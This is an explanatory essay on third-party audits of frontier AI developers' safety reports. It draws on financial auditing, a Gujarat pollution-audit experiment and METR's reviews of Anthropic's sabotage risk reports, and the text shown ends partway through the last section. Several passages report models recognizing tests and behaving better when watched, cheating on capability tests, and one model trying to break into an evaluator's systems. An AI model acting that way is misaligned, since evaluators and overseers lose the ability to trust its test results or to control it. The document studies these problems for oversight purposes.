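# Independent audit opinions on frontier AI developers' safety reports

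## What an audit opinion is and when it tells a reader something

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They assess the risks of their own models and publish the findings in safety reports. An audit opinion on such a report is an outside party's signed conclusion about whether a stated claim or practice meets stated criteria. Investors have long relied on opinions of this kind about companies' financial statements. The practice is new in AI safety, and in most arrangements so far the opinion is non-binding, meaning that neither the developer nor a regulator has a duty to act on it. The value of a non-binding opinion to a reader depends largely on how likely the auditor would have been to sign it if the claim were false.

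### The documents under review

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, chiefly help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reported that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two steps that most frameworks share. Staff test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

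A system card accompanies a new model and reports its test results, often with little detail on how the developer reached them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A risk report usually makes a broader case about how much danger the developer's models pose, including models that only its own staff use, and why the developer considers the danger tolerable. Below, "safety report" means any document in which a developer makes claims about the risks of its models or how it handles them. The Frontier Model Forum gives a typical claim: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development".

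An outsider can do little to check that sentence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and rarely lets anyone see whether the result would hold elsewhere or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Publishing more would help only up to a point. A full account of the biological threats that worry a developer, and of how its safeguards work, would be useful to an attacker. Other details take an expert to interpret, and some models never leave the company, so no customer can try them.

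Another reason the developer's own word is weak evidence is that the company that wants to sell a model also decides whether it is too dangerous to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or to sign off early. Homewood and colleagues note that directors, senior managers and employees on other projects, like the public, often cannot tell whether their colleagues follow the framework. Some of an opinion's most attentive readers may therefore be inside the developer.

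### The parts of an attestation

Accountants use "attestation" for work that ends in a conclusion about someone else's claim. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is the Malaysian edition of the international standard for such work on matters other than past financial results. It requires at least three parties: the party responsible for the matter (here the developer), the practitioner who examines it (the auditor) and the intended users, who will rely on the result. It also requires a claim and criteria for judging that claim, which the users must be able to see. The auditor gathers evidence, then signs and dates a written conclusion.

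Suppose a developer claims that, before each release in the first half of the year, it ran every test its safety framework requires. The criteria are the framework's list of tests. Test logs, release dates and interviews with the staff who ran the tests could serve as evidence. The auditor's conclusion then covers only that list and those six months. The scope of an audit is the claims, systems and period that the auditor has agreed to examine.

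Under the standard, criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, since without such criteria "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". Nobody can audit the claim that "the model is safe" until the criteria specify whom it is safe against, on which tasks and with which safeguards switched on. The quality of the evidence matters as well as the amount. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

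An auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the developer complied." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, typically asking staff more questions and testing fewer controls, and states the conclusion negatively, as in "nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the developer did not comply." Because the two conclusions may sound alike to a layperson, the standard requires the auditor to state in a limited-assurance report that the assurance is substantially lower. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, limited assurance can range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable. Brundage and colleagues want a finer scale for AI, with four levels,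 the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the developer.

The names for the possible results come from financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under *AS 3101*, an auditor gives an unqualified, or clean, opinion after concluding that the accounts as a whole are fair "in all material respects", meaning free of errors large enough to matter. *AS 3105* (2017) covers the other results. A qualified opinion is favorable except for a named matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts do not present the company's position fairly. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion, for instance because the evidence was not available.

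Two rules in the American standard are relevant to AI. When a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. But when a client asks for a report on the balance sheet alone and gives full access to the records behind it, the auditor may give a clean opinion on the balance sheet, because the client has narrowed the subject of the audit without restricting the auditor's work on it. Similarly, a clean opinion on a developer's protection against theft of its models is valid for that subject but does not cover the developer's biological weapons tests. A reader can notice that omission only from the statement of scope.

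### Testing, compliance and adequacy

People use "audit" loosely for model testing, compliance reviews and adequacy reviews. In model testing, an evaluator gives a model tasks or attacks and measures what it does. The evaluator can do this without having a claim to check or giving an opinion. In a compliance review, the reviewer checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the framework, as the developer applies it, is good enough to contain the risks.

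Homewood and colleagues rightly insist on distinguishing compliance from adequacy, because a developer can comply perfectly with a framework that demands little. If the framework calls for "appropriate" testing before release, and the developer ran one short test that its staff thought appropriate, an honest auditor may have to sign a clean opinion on compliance, even though the same auditor might sign an adverse opinion if asked about adequacy.

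Compliance is harder to judge than it sounds because frameworks tend to be general. A reviewer can apply the text as it stands, break it into specific controls and check each one, or treat it as a set of processes and rate the maturity of each. Homewood and colleagues discuss all three methods and suggest applying the text as it stands only for a minimal review. Looser methods leave more room for a lenient reading. The developer also writes the criteria and can rewrite them, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that criteria be neutral. Financial audits mostly avoid this problem.

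The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that tests and document reviews also have limits. Rerunning a developer's test can expose coding errors and flukes, though outsiders often struggle to obtain a near-identical model and full details of the original procedure. A review of a test's design can reveal that it measures textbook biology rather than the ability to make a weapon, but it will not catch mistakes in running the test. A review of the argument in a safety report can find gaps in the reasoning, but the reviewer only reads how the developer designed the safeguards and does not see them work. An evaluator using different methods may find risks that the developer never looked for, and the value of this search depends on the evaluator's skill and the time available.

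Until recently, outside reviewers mostly tested models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that outside assurance consisted largely of tests of particular capabilities and of security certificates, with little evidence that it covered compliance with safety frameworks. According to the paper, findings about a model's behavior go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing ways around the safeguards and developers keep changing the model, while findings about who may approve or stop a release last longest. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was correct when issued can mislead within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which it lapses.

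### How far an opinion should move a reader

The information in an opinion can be put as a calculation. A reader starts with some degree of belief that the claim is sound, and Bayes' rule gives the belief that the reader should hold after seeing a clean opinion:

P(sound | clean) = P(sound) × P(clean | sound) ÷ [P(sound) × P(clean | sound) + P(unsound) × P(clean | unsound)]

The last term, P(clean | unsound), is the false clean rate, the probability that the auditor gives a clean opinion when the audited claim is unsound. All numbers in the example below are illustrative.

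Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 0.70 probability of being sound, and that auditors pass 95% of sound claims. A strict auditor has a false clean rate of 30%, meaning it passes 30% of unsound claims. Out of 1,000 such claims, 700 are sound and 300 are unsound. The strict auditor passes 665 of the sound claims and 90 of the unsound ones, so 665 of its 755 clean opinions are deserved, and a clean opinion raises the reader's probability from 0.70 to about 0.88. A lax auditor with a false clean rate of 90% passes 270 of the unsound claims, so its clean opinion raises the probability only to about 0.71. The reader learns almost nothing from the lax auditor's opinion, though it may look exactly like the strict auditor's.

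The table applies the rule to some other situations. For simplicity it treats every opinion that is not clean as adverse.

| What the reader sees | Chance of seeing it if the claim is sound | Chance of seeing it if the claim is unsound | Resulting probability that the claim is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean opinion, strict auditor | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Clean opinion, lax auditor | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
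| Clean opinion, the better of two from strict auditors | 0.998 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Two clean opinions from strict auditors, with both results always published | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Clean opinion, strict auditor, two-thirds of faults out of scope | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Adverse opinion, strict auditor | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

A non-binding opinion can still inform readers, because the formula doesn't depend on whether anyone has to act on it. After an adverse opinion from the strict auditor, the probability that the claim is unsound is about 0.86, and a customer, insurer, journalist or legislator can use that whether or not the developer does. Legal force matters indirectly, by changing the two conditional probabilities. An auditor who is liable for careless work has a reason to take more care, which should lower the false clean rate. But a developer that cannot sell its model without a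 clean opinion has more reason to pressure the auditor.

A clean opinion is weaker evidence when the developer can choose among auditors. Suppose the developer may try two strict auditors, who err independently, and publish only the better result. An unsound claim then has a 51% chance of receiving at least one clean opinion (1 − 0.70 × 0.70), and the probability that a claim with a published clean opinion is sound falls from 0.88 to about 0.82. With five auditors it would fall to about 0.74. With two auditors, if the developer had to publish both opinions, two clean ones would raise it to 0.96. Two auditors can therefore leave a reader better or worse informed than one would, depending on who controls publication. Auditors who rely on the same tests will tend to miss the same faults, so assuming independent errors overstates both the developer's gain from a second try and the reader's gain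 from a second clean opinion.

A developer's right to suppress an opinion has a different effect from a right to shop around for one. With a single auditor, a published clean opinion still justifies a probability of 0.88, but adverse opinions go unpublished. If readers know that an audit took place and that the developer would have published a clean result, they can treat silence as an adverse opinion. If they don't know this, silence could also mean that there was no audit. A reader who thinks there was an even chance that the developer hired an auditor should lower their probability from 0.70 to only about 0.59, whereas a published adverse opinion would have justified 0.14. A public notice at the start of an audit is therefore useful even if the developer controls whether the opinion is published.

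A narrow scope makes an opinion less informative in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose two-thirds of unsound claims fail for reasons outside the auditor's scope. The auditor will pass those claims as often as sound ones, without being at fault, and the effective false clean rate will rise from 30% to about 73%. The clean opinion is then worth 0.75 to a reader who thinks it covers the whole claim.

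Nobody knows the real false clean rate of AI safety audits. The closest concept in the accounting standard is detection risk, the risk that the auditor's procedures miss an error that is there. It is one component of engagement risk, the risk of an inappropriate conclusion on a materially misstated claim, which also includes the chance that the misstatement exists in the first place. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, auditors cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance they plan to obtain. Even in finance, with its long record, the available figures measure how often audit work is deficient, not how often clean opinions are wrong. PCAOB's *Proposed Rules on a Firm's System of Quality Control* reports that in about 40% of the listed-company audits inspectors reviewed from 2022, up from about 29% for 2020, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support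 the opinion, though many of those opinions may still have been correct.

A reader who cannot look up the rate has to estimate it from the factors that might raise it. An auditor may have reasons not to find a fault, or may lack the means to find it.

### Threats to independence

Accountants sort the pressures on an auditor into self-interest, self-review, advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation. In AI audits, these pressures take seven forms: payment, other business, review of one's own work, career ties, control of access, editorial control and rivalry.

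An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to give opinions that will get it hired again. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, rules out any payment that depends on the findings. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations signed it. A flat fee meets that condition, but the auditor still hopes for the next contract, especially if it is small. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and exposed to financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate. Funding auditors through donations does not guarantee independence either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's code of minimum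 conditions for evaluators, allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

An auditor's other business with a developer can be worth many times the audit fee. The letter says that evaluators working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it. NPR reported that when Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture for such work in September 2026, Accenture already had a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies.

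An auditor that helps a developer can end up reviewing its own work. The Frontier Model Forum lists designing specialized tests for a developer's internal use among the functions of outsiders. That is a sensible use of scarce experts, but a firm that designed a test is poorly placed to judge later whether the test was good.

Bak-Coleman's critique mainly targets career ties. As Bak-Coleman reads AEF-1, its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and the code is also lenient about ties through family and friends. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a hypothetical evaluator whom the developer offers a much better paid job during the evaluation. An outside reader cannot tell whether anyone has used these loopholes. Brundage and colleagues ask for cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either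 direction. Auditors can also become too close to a developer without any job offer. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a developer's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Control of access may well be the developer's strongest means of influencing an audit, because there is nothing to audit without the model, the records and the staff. The developer decides who gets access, when and for how long. A rule can govern the terms of the current evaluation, but Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address the evaluator's wish to be invited to the next one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told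 NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Editorial control is the power to approve, change or cut what an outside reviewer publishes. A developer with this power can suppress parts of a review, and readers usually cannot tell how much was suppressed. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers have real secrets to protect, so some redaction is probably unavoidable. Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical.

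Rivalry, unlike the other threats, can bias a reviewer against the developer. A reviewer who competes with the developer may gain from an adverse opinion, which could lower the other conditional probability, the chance that a sound claim passes. If a hostile reviewer fails 40% of sound claims instead of 5%, the probability that a claim with an adverse opinion is unsound falls from 0.86 to about 0.43. Two competitors who review each other may also agree to be lenient. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar control by one. The open letter is stricter and excludes evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern.

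### The limits of evaluation science

An auditor free of all seven pressures would still pass unsound claims if the available tests could not find the faults. Evaluators acknowledged this limit in 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results have more sources of variation as testing expands from a model to a system to several interacting agents: "It's a mess." Testing still has value. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that current models which game their tasks are not doing so in pursuit of a very long-term goal, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluation results among the best evidence on safety that the industry has.

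Models increasingly recognize tests, and this difficulty worries evaluators most. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce published an experiment on a related effect. Krywko reports that its researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically with users who appeared to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do.

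This error is worse for an auditor than random noise. Noise can make a sound model look unsound or an unsound model look sound, whereas a model that behaves better in front of examiners specifically raises the rate of false clean opinions. Evaluators disagree on a remedy. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling everyday use does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

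Models also cheat on capability tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests, and it presents the resulting count as a lower bound because the monitor may miss cases. One cyber test was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. An auditor who saw only the scores from such tests would not have known about the cheating or the attempted break-in.

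Shared standards might narrow the differences between evaluators, and work on them has begun. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI researchers complained in July 2025 that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's wishes, relied on anecdote and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. A year later the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gave third-party evaluators common guidance on behalf of ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. Some government advice is still elementary. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, asks evaluators to state why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. The need for such a request suggests that evaluators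 are still far from having the fixed criteria that an attestation requires.

Some of the limits come more from a lack of time than from the science. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five days for its Astra model and received four. A financial auditor whose client restricted the work that much would have to consider a disclaimer of opinion. SecureBio, which had no such rule to rely on, narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall.

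## Changing who pays the auditor: the pollution experiment in Gujarat

Economists have tested one of these pressures, payment by the audited company, in a randomized experiment on factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They changed the way about half of the factories in the study got their auditors, then had the pollution measured again to check the auditors' reports.

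### The old system

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, because the regulator's inspections had failed to enforce the legal limits. Each factory in the study chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and send a report to the factory and the regulator. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

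These rules left auditors with a reason to please their clients, since a reputation for leniency brought in work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, but taking and analyzing the samples at a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer from these prices that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the readings. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them, so although the audits were compulsory, the auditors' opinions were close to non-binding in practice. Industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

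### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one as a control group.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.

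Teams from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "backchecks" covered the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not where the next one would be.

In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how far an auditor's readings differed from the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same. Near the end of that year the colleges also backchecked a sample of control factories, without warning the auditors or affecting their pay.

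### Truer reports

The legal limit for dust from a boiler stack was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, and 7% were above it. In the backchecks, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit. If the factories had been adjusting their equipment to just meet the limit, the backchecks would have shown the same cluster. The auditors also reported too few very low readings, probably because inventing a reading just under the limit cost less than documenting a very low one.

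Across all pollutants, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. If we treat each reading as a small audit opinion and the backcheck as the truth, the gap between the two also gives a minimum for the false clean rate, which nobody can yet estimate for AI audits.

| All pollutants, end of second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
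| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| False clean rate, at least | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as compliant was compliant, at most | 66% | 92% |

A clean reading was useful evidence of compliance under the new system but weak evidence under the old one, where it raised the probability of compliance from 56% to at most 66%. For dust alone, it raised the probability from 41% to at most 44%, which makes the old system's auditors about as uninformative as the lax auditor in the earlier illustration.

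The same audit firms reported differently when the terms of their work changed, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems, they found that readings from factories under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

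### Lower emissions, and a regulator who could punish

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the MIT research center the economists worked with, puts the fall at 28%.

The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. A few control factories with extreme readings also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

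The dirtiest factories made almost all of the cuts in pollution, probably because an honest audit report put them at risk of the regulator's harshest measures, which were closure notices and orders to cut off utilities. The regulator seldom used these measures when a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but it used them over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit. About one factory in ten had lost its utilities at least once in the year before the study.

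The experiment cannot show whether honest reports would have changed the factories' behavior if nobody had been able to punish the factories. More checking does not guarantee results either. In a parallel experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections and assigned the extra ones at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly, and they suspect that the random inspections were poorly targeted.

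### One package, several possible causes

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool and the backchecks together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The 80% fall is therefore the combined effect of all three, and the experiment doesn't show what a central pool would achieve alone.

Duflo and colleagues have some evidence on the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. But accuracy pay started at the same time for every factory under the new system, so this is a comparison over time and weaker than a randomized one. Backchecks may also have had a separate effect, since auditors in the control group who had recently had a reading backchecked reported more accurately afterwards.

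The researchers rely mostly on economic reasoning to argue for keeping the parts together. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee, or share it with the client, and still invent the readings. Backchecks do little if factories can still choose lenient auditors. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. This reasoning is persuasive, but two years may be too short to reveal how people would get around the system. The researchers mention that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

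Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random and factories pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require auditors' work to be double-checked.

Later evidence is less encouraging. India's national auditor, the CAG, examined audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 review, lists air readings that did not match the regulator's own data and missing calculations of total emissions that the regulator had never queried. The public could not see the reports. The review does not refute the earlier result, because its sample included power stations and refineries, which differ from the small and medium-sized factories in the experiment. But it suggests that independent assignment cannot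 make up for a regulator that fails to follow up on the audit reports it receives.

### The American reform after Enron

Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from it, and Tech Policy Press recounts that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Gujarat's auditors had a similar but smaller conflict of interest, since they also sold environmental consulting. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 44% of factories in the control group hired a consultant in 2010, at an average price well above that of an audit.

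The U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*, 2002) created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Every year the board inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes part of its findings, but criticism of a firm's quality controls stays private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. The Act also restricts which other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

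Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, had argued for making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors, is instead funded by a pooled levy on listed companies and brokers. The SEC approved a levy of $306 million for 2026 (SEC, 2026).

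A PCAOB inspection also differs from a backcheck because inspectors judge the auditor's work instead of repeating a measurement. They choose most of the audits they inspect based on apparent risk, so their deficiency rates depend partly on this selection and on how strictly they judge the work.

At the four largest accounting firms, PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 26% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 20% in 2024, and Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 8% for 2025. Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) reports that the board's staff also see better audits across a broad range of firms. A skeptical commentary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), notes that the earlier trend pointed to 17% and that the board has not explained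 the sudden improvement. The audits may have improved, but an outsider cannot tell better audits from gentler inspections without a second check on the inspector.

### What carries over to AI

Backchecks work only when a second person can repeat the measurement. This is possible for some claims in safety reports. For example, a second auditor could take a random sample of a developer's claims that it ran the tests its framework requires before a release, and check them against the records. Test scores are harder to recheck. A judgment that safeguards are adequate is harder still, because there is no accepted measurement to show which auditor is wrong when two disagree.

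Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm in such cases. Without an agreed correct answer, the fund would have to reward agreement with the second auditor, which would give auditors a reason to use the usual methods instead of searching for a risk that others had missed. The backchecks in Gujarat also came unannounced, whereas the factories knew the dates of their audits and could have run cleaner on the day. Surprise may be harder to achieve with an AI model, because one that can detect tests may detect the repeat test too.

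If each of the twelve companies that Homewood and colleagues counted had one audit a year, backchecking 20% of the audits would produce two or three backchecks a year, too few to learn much about any auditor's accuracy. Rechecking some claims in every audit would make more sense.

Random assignment is also less effective when the pool of auditors is small. An auditor who may draw the same developer again in a year or two, or may want a job there, still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Excluding auditors with conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. Yearly draws would also be wasteful, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for financial audits, which have the same problem.

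In a small market, auditors with few clients and a public name may have more reason to protect their reputation. Even in Gujarat, the more accurate auditors seem to have earned more, and their clients faced fewer costly penalties. But the estimates rest on only 17 auditors, and the difference in pay could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think cleaner factories hired good auditors to signal to the regulator that they would comply. That signal was useful because the regulator knew which auditors were good and could punish factories. If no regulator acts on the audit opinion about an AI developer, customers, insurers or investors would have to reward the developer for choosing a strict auditor.

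In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press a pooled fund to pay for assessments of AI developers. Leading developers would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They also propose entry requirements for assessors, rotation after a set period, a protected channel for reporting interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Currently, a developer usually picks its own reviewer, as Anthropic did when it hired Accenture.

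The plan would stop developers from paying assessors directly, but it includes neither random assignment nor systematic backchecks. The reasoning of Duflo and colleagues implies that a pool without checks leaves room for side payments and careless work. Setting the fee would also be difficult because AI audits have no standard price, whereas the researchers in Gujarat could start from the regulator's own charges for sampling. A fee set too low would again reward auditors for skipping work.

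Koivula and Tlaie's fund would also depend on the companies whose models it assessed. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked its assessor could stop paying, and with only a handful of contributors, losing any one of them would hurt the fund. The factories in Gujarat could not opt out this way, because the regulator could close a factory that failed to submit an audit.

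## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025 Anthropic has invited METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to review its risk reports. METR takes no fee, so it doesn't have the financial incentive that made Gujarat's auditors lenient. It still faces other pressures, because Anthropic decides what METR may see and can remove confidential material from what METR publishes. By November 2026 METR had published four reviews, along with a longer study of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. In every review it agreed that the risk was low, but it often found the evidence weaker than Anthropic had made it sound.

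### The 2025 pilot

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within a research nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. As ARC Evals, it helped develop the idea of a safety framework, and Anthropic thanked it for advice on the first version of Anthropic's framework. By late 2025, METR (2025) listed risk assessment as one of its three main lines of work, alongside measuring capabilities and studying how to monitor models.

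In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that later contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It argued mainly that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

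According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team and sample data from its tests. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a capability. To catch misstatements, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR approach other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person when it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

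The checklist did expose an error. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads its reasoning will then miss them.

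METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals "instinctually", without reasoning about them in writing, and might recognize tests more often than Anthropic allowed for. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had addressed the others.

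Anthropic withheld small passages of its report from the public, mostly about training methods, and METR judged these redactions reasonable. Anthropic also checked METR's text for confidential material and made no changes. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. The review could catch honest mistakes, but its false clean rate, as used in the earlier calculation, might have been high if Anthropic had tried to deceive METR.

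### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar claim about a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again drew on the unredacted text, including five passages withheld from the public, and on an internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but was uncertain about one of the four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

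METR had its own reasons for doubt. When it measured the abilities of Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which the predecessor did, although it used different detection methods for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Anthropic's tests had also missed some mild misbehavior, so METR suspected that they had missed more. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

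METR then reviewed the section on the risk of AI automating research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's broader February risk report. If AI took over AI research, models might improve faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Most of its tests for this had become too easy for models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

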